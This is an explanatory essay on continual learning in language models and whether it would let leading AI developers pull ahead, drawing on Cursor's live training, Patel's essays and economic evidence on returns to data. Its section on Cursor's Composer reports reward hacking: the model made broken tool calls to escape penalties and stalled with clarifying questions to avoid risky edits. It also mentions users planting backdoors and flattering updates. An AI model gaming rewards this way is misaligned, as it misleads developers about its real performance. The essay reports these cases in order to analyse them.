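# Continual learning and competition between AI developers

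## What continual learning is and why it might change competition between AI developers

Continual learning is when an AI model keeps learning from experience after its release, and retains both what it learns and what it already knew. People normally learn this way. For example, a bookkeeper makes fewer mistakes in her second year at a firm than in her first month. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly do not learn this way. Their developers train them, release them and later replace them, and between release and replacement the models stay the same, however much work they do.

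Some observers expect this to change, and expect the AI industry to change with it. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast on AI, argued in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that the developer with the best model would pull further ahead, that customers would find it hard to switch developers, and that developers would feel pressure to release their best models earlier. How much of his argument holds depends on the kind of continual learning, since the term covers at least four different things.

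### How developers train, release and replace a model

A language model is an artificial neural network with a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and the developer adjusts the weights after each error. Later training aims to make the model useful. The developer trains the model towards answers that people rate highly, or has it attempt tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems, and reinforces whatever led to success.

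All this happens in large blocks before release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026. The weights then stay fixed during deployment, when people outside the developer use the model, even if those users praise or correct its answers.

A model does adapt within a single session, using everything in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Some windows hold a million tokens (words or fragments of words). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that a person would need days or weeks to read that much. But the adaptation lasts only as long as the text stays in the window. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an online essay, likens this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. S&P Global (2026) described a common belief that AI applications learn on the job, and pointed out that most deployed systems do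 not update their weights in use.

The main obstacle to training a model continuously after release is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights to store many things, so changing them to add something new overwrites something old. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it still affects large language models. Another worry is that malicious users could manipulate a constantly updating model into behaving badly. So developers instead train new versions on a mix of old and new material, which helps preserve the old knowledge, and test each version before it replaces the last.

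### Four things called continual learning

Suppose a small furniture importer uses an AI assistant to do its accounts, and the firm's bookkeeper corrects it twice in the first month. She tells it to count freight on incoming stock as part of the cost of that stock, not as a general delivery expense. She also tells it that one supplier sends every invoice twice, so it should ignore the second copy. The freight rule applies to nearly any importer, but the rule about duplicate invoices applies only to this firm.

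The simplest way to retain the corrections is to save them outside the model, in a file or database, and have the model read the relevant entries before it starts on the next batch of invoices. *Memento-Skills* (2026) treats this kind of learning as a separate stage after pre-training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), in which an agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps, builds up a store of skills while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent built on Mistral Large received verdicts on its work and corrections afterwards. With a memory for these, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in an unchanging store, and the method solved 22 of 84 tasks that the agents had previously failed.

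Agents that keep notes can retrieve them in the wrong situation. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns a repair rule from one type of bug and is later shown the rule while working on another type, where it doesn't apply. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a second learning loop to address this, in which the agent uses its results to adjust how it manages its memory, and argues that continual learning doesn't require changing the model's weights. The importer's notes would keep both corrections nearly word for word, and the direct benefit would go to the importer.

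A developer can also update a model's weights for one customer. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which according to Transformer take up about as much memory as a short phone video. Google lets businesses adapt its Gemini models this way. Amazon's Nova Forge service, which S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) singled out in January, lets companies build private variants of a model. Start-ups have entered the field too, including Engram. Its Jessy Lin argued in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Memory and Continual Learning* that models now lack an understanding of new and changing contexts more than they lack raw intelligence.

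Weights trained on the importer's books might retain how it treats duplicate invoices, along with many small habits that nobody wrote down. Again the importer benefits, and so does the developer that hosts the customised model. But small add-ons can't hold a large change in skill, and a full private copy of the weights is expensive to run. A chip has to read the weights from memory at each step whether it is producing one response or thousands, so a copy is economical only when many requests share it. Patel put the efficient number for DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, at more than 2,400 simultaneous responses, and guessed that running a private copy for one person might be a hundred or more times less efficient. On those figures, a multinational could have its own full copy, but the furniture importer would have to use an add-on or notes.

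Notes and private weights are both forms of per-customer learning, in which the improvement stays with the customer whose work produced it. In pooled learning, the developer updates one shared model with lessons from many customers. The freight rule would go into the shared weights, and the next importer to sign up, possibly a direct competitor of the first, would get an assistant that already applied it. The developer would have a better product to sell to everybody. The rule about duplicate invoices probably wouldn't end up in the shared weights, because it suits one firm and would be useless or harmful to the rest.

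Pooling is hard partly because a model's weights learn slowly from few examples. Patel illustrates this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* with Meta's Llama 3 70B, which stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window but 0.075 bits for each token of its training text, about 35 million times less. A model can therefore use a correction immediately within a session, but may need to be trained on the same lesson a great many times before its weights retain it. The online learning that companies have shipped so far, such as in the code editor Cursor, teaches a model one narrow lesson using data from a huge number of users.

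Patel's favoured remedy is on-policy self-distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and here both are copies of the same model. One copy has the whole session, including corrections, in its context window. The other attempts the task without the session, and the developer trains it, token by token, towards the predictions the first copy would have made. If this works, the model's weights retain what it learned in the session, with little damage to what they already encoded.

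Periodic retraining on stored sessions is similar to pooled learning but slower. The developer saves users' sessions, selects the useful ones and trains the next version of the model on them. The weights don't change between versions, so the developer has time to filter the sessions and test the new version before release. The importer's freight correction might be selected and appear in a new version months later. Everyone who uses that version would benefit, whether or not the importer was still a customer.

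The interval between training runs can shrink. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, said in a comment on an earlier essay by Patel (2025) that developers in the scenario add a fine-tuning run every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real jobs. Daily retraining would differ little from pooled learning.

### How Patel's argument developed

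Patel's essay, which Kokotajlo was answering, appeared in June 2025 and was more about what AI could do than who would profit from it. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast with language models, and he found the models mediocre at the work and unable to get better at it. He compared using them to a saxophone lesson in which a student tries the instrument once, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student. That student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails, the teacher refines the instructions for the student after him. Patel argued that no set of instructions would ever produce a saxophonist this way, yet users had no other way to teach a model.

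Zvi Mowshowitz was not convinced by Patel's argument. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he replied that the instructions can run to millions of tokens, that the teacher can send in the same student in the same state of mind as often as he likes, and that the student can build tools. He thought that notes, small add-on weights and occasional fine-tuning could cover much of what Patel found missing, especially stylistic preferences. The disagreement matters for competition because it is about which of the four kinds will be good enough. If notes are enough, much of the learning can be stored in files outside the model.

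Patel also argued in June 2025 that copies of a model could "amalgamate their learnings", which human workers can't do, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. He thought such a system might become a superintelligence quite quickly without further advances in algorithms. He did not expect this soon, and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person.

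In November 2025 Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Sutskever pictured a superintelligence as a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who would still have to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, by trial and error, after being deployed. Patel suggested to Nadella that learning on the job would bring enormous value to whichever model company was ahead. Nadella agreed that if a single model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continually, "that's game set match and you shut shop". But he didn't think the market looked like that, because programmers were already using several models, much as companies use several kinds of database. He also doubted that any one model's advantage from data would extend to every field, country and type of customer at the same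 time.

A month later, Patel (2025) took a position closer to Nadella's in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He relayed researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion for how the merging might work, in which specialised agents do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which distils it in batches. But he did not expect runaway gains for the first developer to achieve continual learning. He thought it would arrive gradually, rivals would copy each step, and returns to further deployment would probably diminish. He also noted that earlier supposedly self-reinforcing advantages, such as user engagement with chatbots, had done very little to reduce competition.

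By the following summer, Patel's emphasis had shifted. Amodei had told him in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, though Amodei also thought that AI companies could earn trillions of dollars without it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, written after that interview, Patel described a scenario for the end of 2027 in which an AI works beside its user for a week, the user gives it a thumbs up, and the base model absorbs what it learned. In this scenario, experience in deployment has become the main source of improvement, and each user benefits from everyone's sessions. In the August essay, he argued that once deployment is part of training, the returns to being ahead will accelerate. He conceded that merging many customers' separately updated weights into one model may be harder than updating a single customer's,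 but expected developers to manage it "in due time". He did not address his own objections from the previous December.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in order, the case that continual learning will change competition, and that safety will pay for it, runs as follows.

1. Models will learn lastingly from deployment. What a model picks up while it works for users will outlive the session.
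2. More use brings more improvement. The model that does more work, on harder jobs and with more feedback, will get better faster.
3. A better model draws more use, so a lead grows. New users choose the best model, their work improves it further, and rivals fall behind.
4. A model that has learned a customer's work is costly to leave. The customer would have to train a replacement from scratch, as if it had dismissed an experienced employee.
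5. Developers therefore release sooner and fight harder for users. While a developer holds a model back, a competitor's model may be learning from customers.
6. Safety investment suffers. Developers spend less money, computing power, staff time and delay on making their models safe.

Patel's August essay contains some form of the first five premises, but not the sixth. He wrote that continual learning would upset current safety methods, most of which assume fixed weights, but he did not predict how much developers would spend on safety. The sixth premise is based on the idea that safety work competes with everything else a developer must do to survive. In the February interview with Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things harder still.

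Either pooled or per-customer learning would satisfy the first premise. The claims that more use brings more improvement, and that a lead therefore grows, hold only with pooled learning or with retraining frequent enough to substitute for it. Under purely per-customer learning, a developer with ten thousand business clients has ten thousand separately improved assistants, and the next client starts with the same base model as the first did. Total use would not improve the product that new customers compare when choosing between developers.

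The claim that continual learning makes customers harder to lose depends only on per-customer learning. Pooled learning gives a customer no reason to stay, because a newcomer gets the same shared model as a client of five years. If the furniture importer moves its accounts elsewhere, it loses what the assistant had learned about its suppliers and habits, even if no lessons were ever shared between clients. Either effect could therefore occur without the other. One developer might come to dominate the market through pooling alone, while its customers remained free to leave. If learning were only per-customer, several developers might each keep their existing clients, and none would gain on the others by being used more.

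Either kind of continual learning could create pressure to release early. If learning is pooled, a developer that delays release by a month loses a month of lessons from users. If it is per-customer, delay gives a rival time to sign up clients who will later be reluctant to switch. The premise about safety depends only on the pressure being real and on developers responding to it by cutting safety work, whichever kind of learning causes it.

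## How AI models learn from their users today

The first premise of the argument is that models will retain what they learn from deployment. This already happens in a narrow form. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained two of its models on users' reactions, releasing new versions several times a day. It has published a fair amount about the process, including some of its failures.

### Learning when to make a suggestion

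The earlier of the two models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs at every keystroke or cursor movement, over 400 million times a day according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. RL, or reinforcement learning, adjusts a model's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

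Tab showed too many unwanted suggestions, so Cursor trained it with a reward that penalizes them. In Jackson and colleagues' simplified version, the model scores 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore scores 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores −0.15. A model trained on this reward learns to show suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, without a separate filter.

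The method needs fresh data because the calculation that turns rewards into weight changes works only for suggestions made by the version being trained. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions from users. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the gain would have come from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. That would make the editor less distracting, but it is weak evidence that the model got better at programming.

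Acceptance is also an imperfect measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that GitHub at first optimised its rival assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub then added other measures, such as how many accepted characters were still in the code later.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer has a harder job than Tab. It is an agent that reads files, runs commands and makes edits across a whole project. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it on live use:

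1. Cursor deploys a version of the model, called a checkpoint, and its software records how users respond.
2. It collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights in light of the rewards, and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has got significantly worse.
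5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, this speed keeps the data close to what the current version would produce. The signal is still noisy, and Jackson and colleagues report needing large batches to make progress. A product with a hundredth of Cursor's traffic would take far longer to collect a batch that large.

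Developers more commonly train coding models in simulated environments, where the model works on a copy of a software project and automated tests check the result. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is easy to simulate the computer but not the person using it. Cursor's Federico Cassano also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell it is in a fake environment. Training on live use avoids both problems.

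Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. The test ran in Auto, the setting where Cursor picks the model. Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. If 80 of every 100 edits had stayed in the code before, a relative rise of 2.28% would make that about 82.

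These improvements are real but small, and outsiders can't check them. The post omits the number of users, the length of the test, the margin of error, and whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gains at Cursor's scale. But the post also omits the number of five-hour cycles behind them, which matters more for the argument about competition. Without that number, readers can't work out how much a given amount of extra use improved the model, or whether the improvement was slowing down.

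### How Composer gamed its rewards

A model in training often finds ways to raise its reward without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Live training offers more opportunities for this because every step between the user's reaction and the final reward can contain a loophole. Jackson and colleagues describe two loopholes that Composer found.

Composer uses tools, such as commands that read a file. Cursor at first threw out any training example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for the examples Cursor threw out. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

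In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This fault was harder to see because good programmers also ask questions when instructions are ambiguous. The reward never pushed the model back towards editing, so the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

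Jackson and colleagues consider live training partly self-correcting, because users with work to do will complain about a model that cheats, whereas in a simulation the cheating just gets a higher score. That is plausible for faults that irritate users, but complaints would help less with faults that users like or never notice, such as code that looks right and fails months later. In both published cases, engineers fixed the problem by looking at the data and rewriting the reward, so Composer's automatic loop still depends on people to notice when something goes wrong.

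### Where Cursor's larger gains came from

Composer's biggest advance came from more conventional training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists CursorBench scores of 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.9 to 61.7. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0 on CursorBench. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model (one that anyone may download and adapt) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a large body of code, then with reinforcement learning in simulated sessions.

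The sizes of the two gains aren't directly comparable, because one is in a benchmark score and the other is in the share of edits that users keep. But the report attributes the jump in ability to training done in large blocks before release. Use contributed indirectly, since Cursor designed the training tasks to resemble what its users do.

Cursor could update a model every five hours, but it later built its most capable general models in separate, long training runs. *Introducing Grok 4.5* presents a model that Cursor built with SpaceXAI for finance, legal work and data science as well as software. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of how programmers and agents work together. This is periodic retraining on stored sessions, and Cursor published no estimate of how much the sessions helped. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor,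 2026). Grok 4.5's successor, Grok 4.6, came from another long training run, and Cursor credits the result to curated data generated by models, high-quality engineering data and a better training recipe.

Composer therefore supports the first premise for products whose users do one broad type of work, generate an enormous number of examples, and mostly react within an hour. Live training makes the model better at whatever affects those reactions. Cursor has published no test of whether the same updates made Composer better at unfamiliar kinds of programming, or at anything outside programming. It plans to extend the method to longer tasks, where feedback would be rarer but clearer, and to particular organisations. Extending it to particular organisations would be a significant step, since Patel observes that no online-learning model has yet learned different things for different users.

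### Why general models are harder to update

Catastrophic forgetting follows from the way training works. A developer shows the network new examples, calculates which changes to the weights would reduce its errors on them, and makes those changes. The calculation doesn't measure the network's older skills, so if a weight changed to help with customs forms also mattered for French grammar, the network's French gets worse. Brains seem to avoid this by dividing the work. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more than smaller ones, so building bigger models may not solve the problem.

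Reinforcement learning appears to do less damage than training on text. Patel argues that it changes the model only as much as a better result requires. Cursor's experience is consistent with this. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, which would fill a terabyte even at one byte each, yet *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts the changes from each training step at a few gigabytes after compression. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

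Even a model that never forgot would need feedback to learn from, and feedback is much scarcer in most jobs than in programming. If the furniture importer's assistant misclassifies a shipment in March, nobody may notice until an accountant reviews the books the following January. By then it would be hard to tell which of thousands of decisions caused the problem. Patel adds that many tasks are not "grindable", meaning that a developer can't repeat them at will. A developer can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same software bug, but can't rerun a court case or election campaign to find out which move won it. Plentiful feedback can also mislead, because people may approve of an answer that flatters them, as OpenAI found with a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025.

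Some users would also teach the model bad things on purpose. Patel asks how a developer that merges lessons from many users would stop one of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A fraudster might open hundreds of accounts and keep rewarding an accounting assistant for treating a certain phrase on an invoice as proof of approval. Per-customer learning would mostly confine the damage to the fraudster's own copies, but pooled learning could spread it to every business that uses the model. Cursor's tests before each release offer some protection, but tests for lost ability may miss a behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers.

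Training on customers' sessions also creates a privacy problem. The importer's sessions contain its suppliers' prices, and a model trained on them might reproduce those prices for a competitor. A developer can delete a file of notes when a customer asks, but it is much harder to remove one customer's influence from weights that thousands of others also shaped. This makes pooled learning difficult even with customers who have agreed to it, and gives developers a reason to filter sessions before training, which takes time.

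### Methods for getting lessons into the weights

Self-distillation trains a model to match a copy of itself that has extra information in its context. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor has already used it in a commercial product to correct small mistakes in long tasks. Suppose the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the job. The final reward will hardly reflect the mistake. So Cursor goes back to the point where it happened and inserts a short hint, in this case a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model assigns a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

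If the hint were the bookkeeper's correction about freight, this would be close to the procedure that Patel hopes will turn experience on the job into lasting skill. However, Cursor constructed the hints itself, used them in training before release, and gave no separate figure for how much they helped. Patel also points out that once the copy without the hint makes an error, the rest of its attempt follows from that error, and the teacher's predictions are not much use on a path it would never have taken. One proposed remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onwards.

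Researchers at Google have tried changing the design of the network instead. Their Titans architecture, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory module to a larger model. According to Transformer, the module updates its own weights during use whenever it encounters something surprising, while the main model stays frozen. This is a form of test-time training, in which a model learns while it is being used. Google followed it in November 2025 with Nested Learning, which arranges the network in layers that change at different speeds. The fast layers adjust immediately to new information, while the slow ones preserve older knowledge.

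HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, beat transformers (the usual design for language models) on several benchmarks. But it had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, roughly a thousandth the size of a leading model. Google's tests measured how well it retained memories, not whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Google's researchers were probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He also pointed out that people still have to feed such models neatly packaged data, and that when several learning systems run at once, it's hard to tell which one made a mistake. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the Nested Learning paper, doubted that his method would be enough by itself.

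Patel suggests a more speculative approach he calls dreaming. A model that had seen a little of a company's work would build a simulation of it and practise there. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, does something similar by simulating dozens of games for each step of a real one. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice. A furniture importer's customers and suppliers would be much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and practising in the simulation would take a huge amount of computing power.

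In November 2026, two pieces of research raised the possibility of having a language model edit weights directly instead of training them. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without the usual training calculations. Astra changed roughly 130,000 of the model's 800 million weights (0.016%), and the small model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

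The result is less like learning than it looks. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the small model could already do mathematics. It got stuck repeating itself on long problems, and the edit repaired that fault. Takehi and colleagues also describe the change as a fix for such loops, though it tripled the score on a test of following instructions as well. The other study, by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, is of a model that adjusts its own weights. According to Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the researchers tested it by giving it a broken version to repair, and larger models did better. If a model could write a new lesson into its weights this way, it might not need thousands of examples. But repairing a known fault is much easier than working out how a month of bookkeeping should change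 the weights.

### What the developers have said and shipped

Transformer reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the field was three to five major papers away from a solution. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* also argues that models that learn by updating their weights may be closer than people commonly assume.

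Douglas's prediction now looks too early, at least for publicly available models. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers in September what technical obstacle might prevent AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, said it might be a persistent gap between training environments and reality, combined with a failure to solve continual learning, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed and added that models often can't check their own work well enough. In late November, Downes still described language models as normally trained and then frozen.

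Google's add-on weights leave Gemini itself unchanged, and Anthropic stores what Claude remembers about a user in a separate database. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic probably use add-on weights internally to save on training costs. In 2020, OpenAI first showed with GPT-3 that a language model could learn from text in its context without any change to its weights.

### Whether long context and notes could be enough

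That ability is the basis of the main rival view, which holds that developers don't need to update weights after release. Patel lays out the argument before rejecting it. Employers often find that a new employee isn't worth the cost for the first six months. If six months of work fitted in a model's context window, the model could reread all of it before every task, and it wouldn't need to be stored anywhere else. Training is extremely inefficient compared with human learning, but it happens once and serves billions of sessions. Performance on the job depends on how well the model learns within a session, which keeps improving. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, similarly told Transformer's readers that continual learning fascinates researchers, but that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from it.

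How much work fits in a context window depends on how the developer records it. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* calculates that a million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of computer use, ten million cover about six hours, and ten billion cover eight months. Text is far more compact. A worker who produced 30,000 tokens of messages and documents a day would take 333 days to fill ten million. So the rival view is much stronger for the importer's accounts, which are nearly all text, than for work that depends on seeing a screen.

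A model that keeps notes needs less space in its context window. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that ordinary improvements in memory files and long context will make this kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It points out that writing a memory is the same task as compaction, which developers already train models to do. In compaction, a model near the end of its context summarises its work so that it can carry on. *Composer 2 Technical Report* offers some evidence that such training works. Cursor rewarded its model Composer for the final result of a task and applied that reward to the summaries written along the way, so the model became less likely to write summaries that lost vital information. It made fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than with a separate summarising prompt. However, these summaries served a single task, and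 a year's notes on a business would be harder to write well.

Part of Patel's reply is about memory. Using his figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, a million tokens of context would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Ten million would take up 3.2 terabytes, and the developer would need that much for every user with a history of that length. He accepts that newer designs greatly reduce these amounts, and he doesn't think network design is the main barrier. This part of his case depends on how much memory context takes up now, so it could weaken within a few years.

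Patel's deeper objection is that remembering everything doesn't make someone good at something. In his essay on learning on the job, he argues that people compress experience into intuition, and that the rare people who can recall pages of random syllables perfectly can find abstractions difficult. Models also tend to perform worse over long contexts. Amodei had suggested to him that this may happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it on long ones. Patel thinks this hints that skills learned in short tasks don't automatically extend to long ones. He adds that a leading developer uses 30 to 50% of its computing power to serve users, and that none of this computation currently improves the model.

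a16z's *Why we need continual learning*, from a venture capital firm, suggests a way to divide the territory. Context is enough when the answer, or pieces of it, already exist somewhere. Weight updates may be necessary for real discoveries, for contests against an adapting opponent, as in security, and for knowledge that people can't put into words. The founders of Engram are betting on the last of these. They told Sequoia Capital that they want a model to know a company the way an employee of several years does.

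For now, the evidence favours notes over weight updates for much office work. The agent in *Learning on the Job* improved greatly with a memory for corrections, without any change to its weights. Patel supports his claim about tacit skill mainly with analogies such as the saxophone lesson. These analogies are good, but a language model that reads a million tokens of notes before each attempt differs from a music student in ways that might matter. A direct test would be to give two copies of one model the same six months of a company's work, store the lessons in files for one and in weights for the other, and compare them on jobs neither had seen.

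## How much a model gains from more use

The second premise is that more use brings more improvement. This is surely true to some extent, since a model that has learned from a million sessions should be better than one that has learned from ten. The effect on competition depends on whether a developer with ten times its rival's use gets a model that is enough better for customers to care. Cursor's live training produced gains of a few percent, but Cursor didn't publish how much use went into them. Economists have measured the effect more carefully in sales forecasting and web search, and in 2026 several teams tried to measure it in language models.

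### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how well a system performs after learning from a given amount of data. Its slope gives the returns to data, or how much a product improves when it learns from more use. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) models these curves by assuming that more data always improves performance but that, beyond some point, each addition helps less than the one before. The assumption of diminishing returns has held up well in practice, but the assumption that more data always helps is less safe when the data come from users, because they sometimes thank a model for incorrect work.

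Predictions of a leader's advantage depend on the shape of the curve. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) explores four candidates, including a power law, a logarithm and an arctangent. All four flatten as data accumulate, and they can be hard to tell apart over a short range. But an arctangent approaches a ceiling, so a rival with enough data performs almost as well as the leader, however much more data the leader has, whereas a logarithm keeps rising without limit, though more and more slowly.

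The gains from pre-training follow a power law, which Patel calls "as weak as exponential growth is strong". Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of use it has learned from. Doubling D cuts the error rate by about 7%, and multiplying D by ten cuts it by about 21%. Halving the error rate takes about a thousand times as much data. If the model gets 10% of invoices wrong after a million sessions, it will get 7.9% wrong after ten million and 6.3% wrong after a hundred million.

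On this curve, a rival with a tenth of the leader's use makes about 26% more errors than the leader, however much both are used. The absolute gap shrinks as use grows, though. Customers might notice the difference between error rates of 10% and 7.9%, but fewer would notice the difference between 1% and 0.79%. A lead in use would be worth far more if the error fell faster with data. If it fell as D^(−0.5), for example, ten times the data would cut it by 68%.

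### More users, more time and harder work

A developer can get more use of its model in three ways, and each teaches the model different things. First, it can sign up more users. If it adds another thousand furniture importers, most of them will send the assistant the same kinds of invoice. Second, the model can work with each user for longer. An assistant that stays with one importer for a year learns how the firm works, and may still be in use there when the accountant finds the assistant's mistakes. Third, users can give the model harder and more varied tasks, such as a dispute with customs. A free chatbot with far more users might therefore learn less that is useful for office work than a smaller product whose customers give it week-long jobs.

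Variety matters because a model learns to handle common cases sooner than rare ones. Suppose it needs about 100 examples of a type of case before it can handle it. Half of an accounting assistant's sessions might involve an ordinary invoice, and one in 100,000 a shipment that customs officers reclassified after the importer had paid the duty. A developer with a million sessions would have 500,000 ordinary invoices and ten reclassified shipments. With ten million sessions, it would have five million and a hundred. The extra nine million sessions would barely improve the model's handling of ordinary invoices, but they would give it enough examples to handle reclassified shipments. Another tenfold increase would cover cases that are ten times rarer.

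This process can produce the power law in the earlier example. If the kth most common type of case makes up a share of sessions proportional to k^(−a), where a is greater than 1, then after D sessions the model has seen enough examples of every type up to a rank proportional to D^(1/a). It still gets the rarer types wrong, and these make up a share of sessions proportional to D^(−(a−1)/a). The error therefore falls as D^(−0.5) when a is 2 and common cases dominate, but only as D^(−0.1) when a is 10/9 and rare cases make up much of the work. A long tail of rare cases slows learning, but it also leaves plenty to learn after a great deal of use.

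More users help a model learn a rare case only if the case comes up again elsewhere. Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem. Patel answers that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, and another for that lab's next small task. If every lab prepares slides differently, a thousand more labs add a thousand things to learn but few extra examples of any one of them. The same is true of the importer's duplicate invoices. When many tasks depend on local habits like these, learning from each customer separately becomes more valuable, but a model shared by all customers improves little.

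### Evidence from Amazon's forecasts

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) used Amazon's sales data to separate the effect of observing more products from the effect of observing the same product for longer. Statistical theory suggests that forecast errors should shrink with the square root of each, so four times as much history would halve one part of the error and four times as many products would halve the other.

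Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved the longer it had sold that product, roughly as the theory suggests, but selling more products made almost no difference. If AI models learned in this way, a developer would gain from keeping customers for a long time but gain little from having more of them. But sales forecasting is a narrow task, and one product's sales may be of little use in predicting another's. The tasks an AI model does for different customers can have much more in common, as with two importers' accounts.

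### Evidence from web search

Search engines offer richer evidence, because they record clicks and learn from them. Researchers often measure quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks on the top result. They can't measure the benefit of more use simply by comparing popular queries with rare ones, because popular queries tend to be easier. For example, nearly everyone who types "facebook.com" wants the same page.

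He, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, avoided this problem by following queries that were new to two large search engines. As a query went from 300 searches to 1,900, its click-through rate rose by about two percentage points. They also pointed out that, because each additional data point improves results less, scale might matter only in a range that any viable entrant could easily reach.

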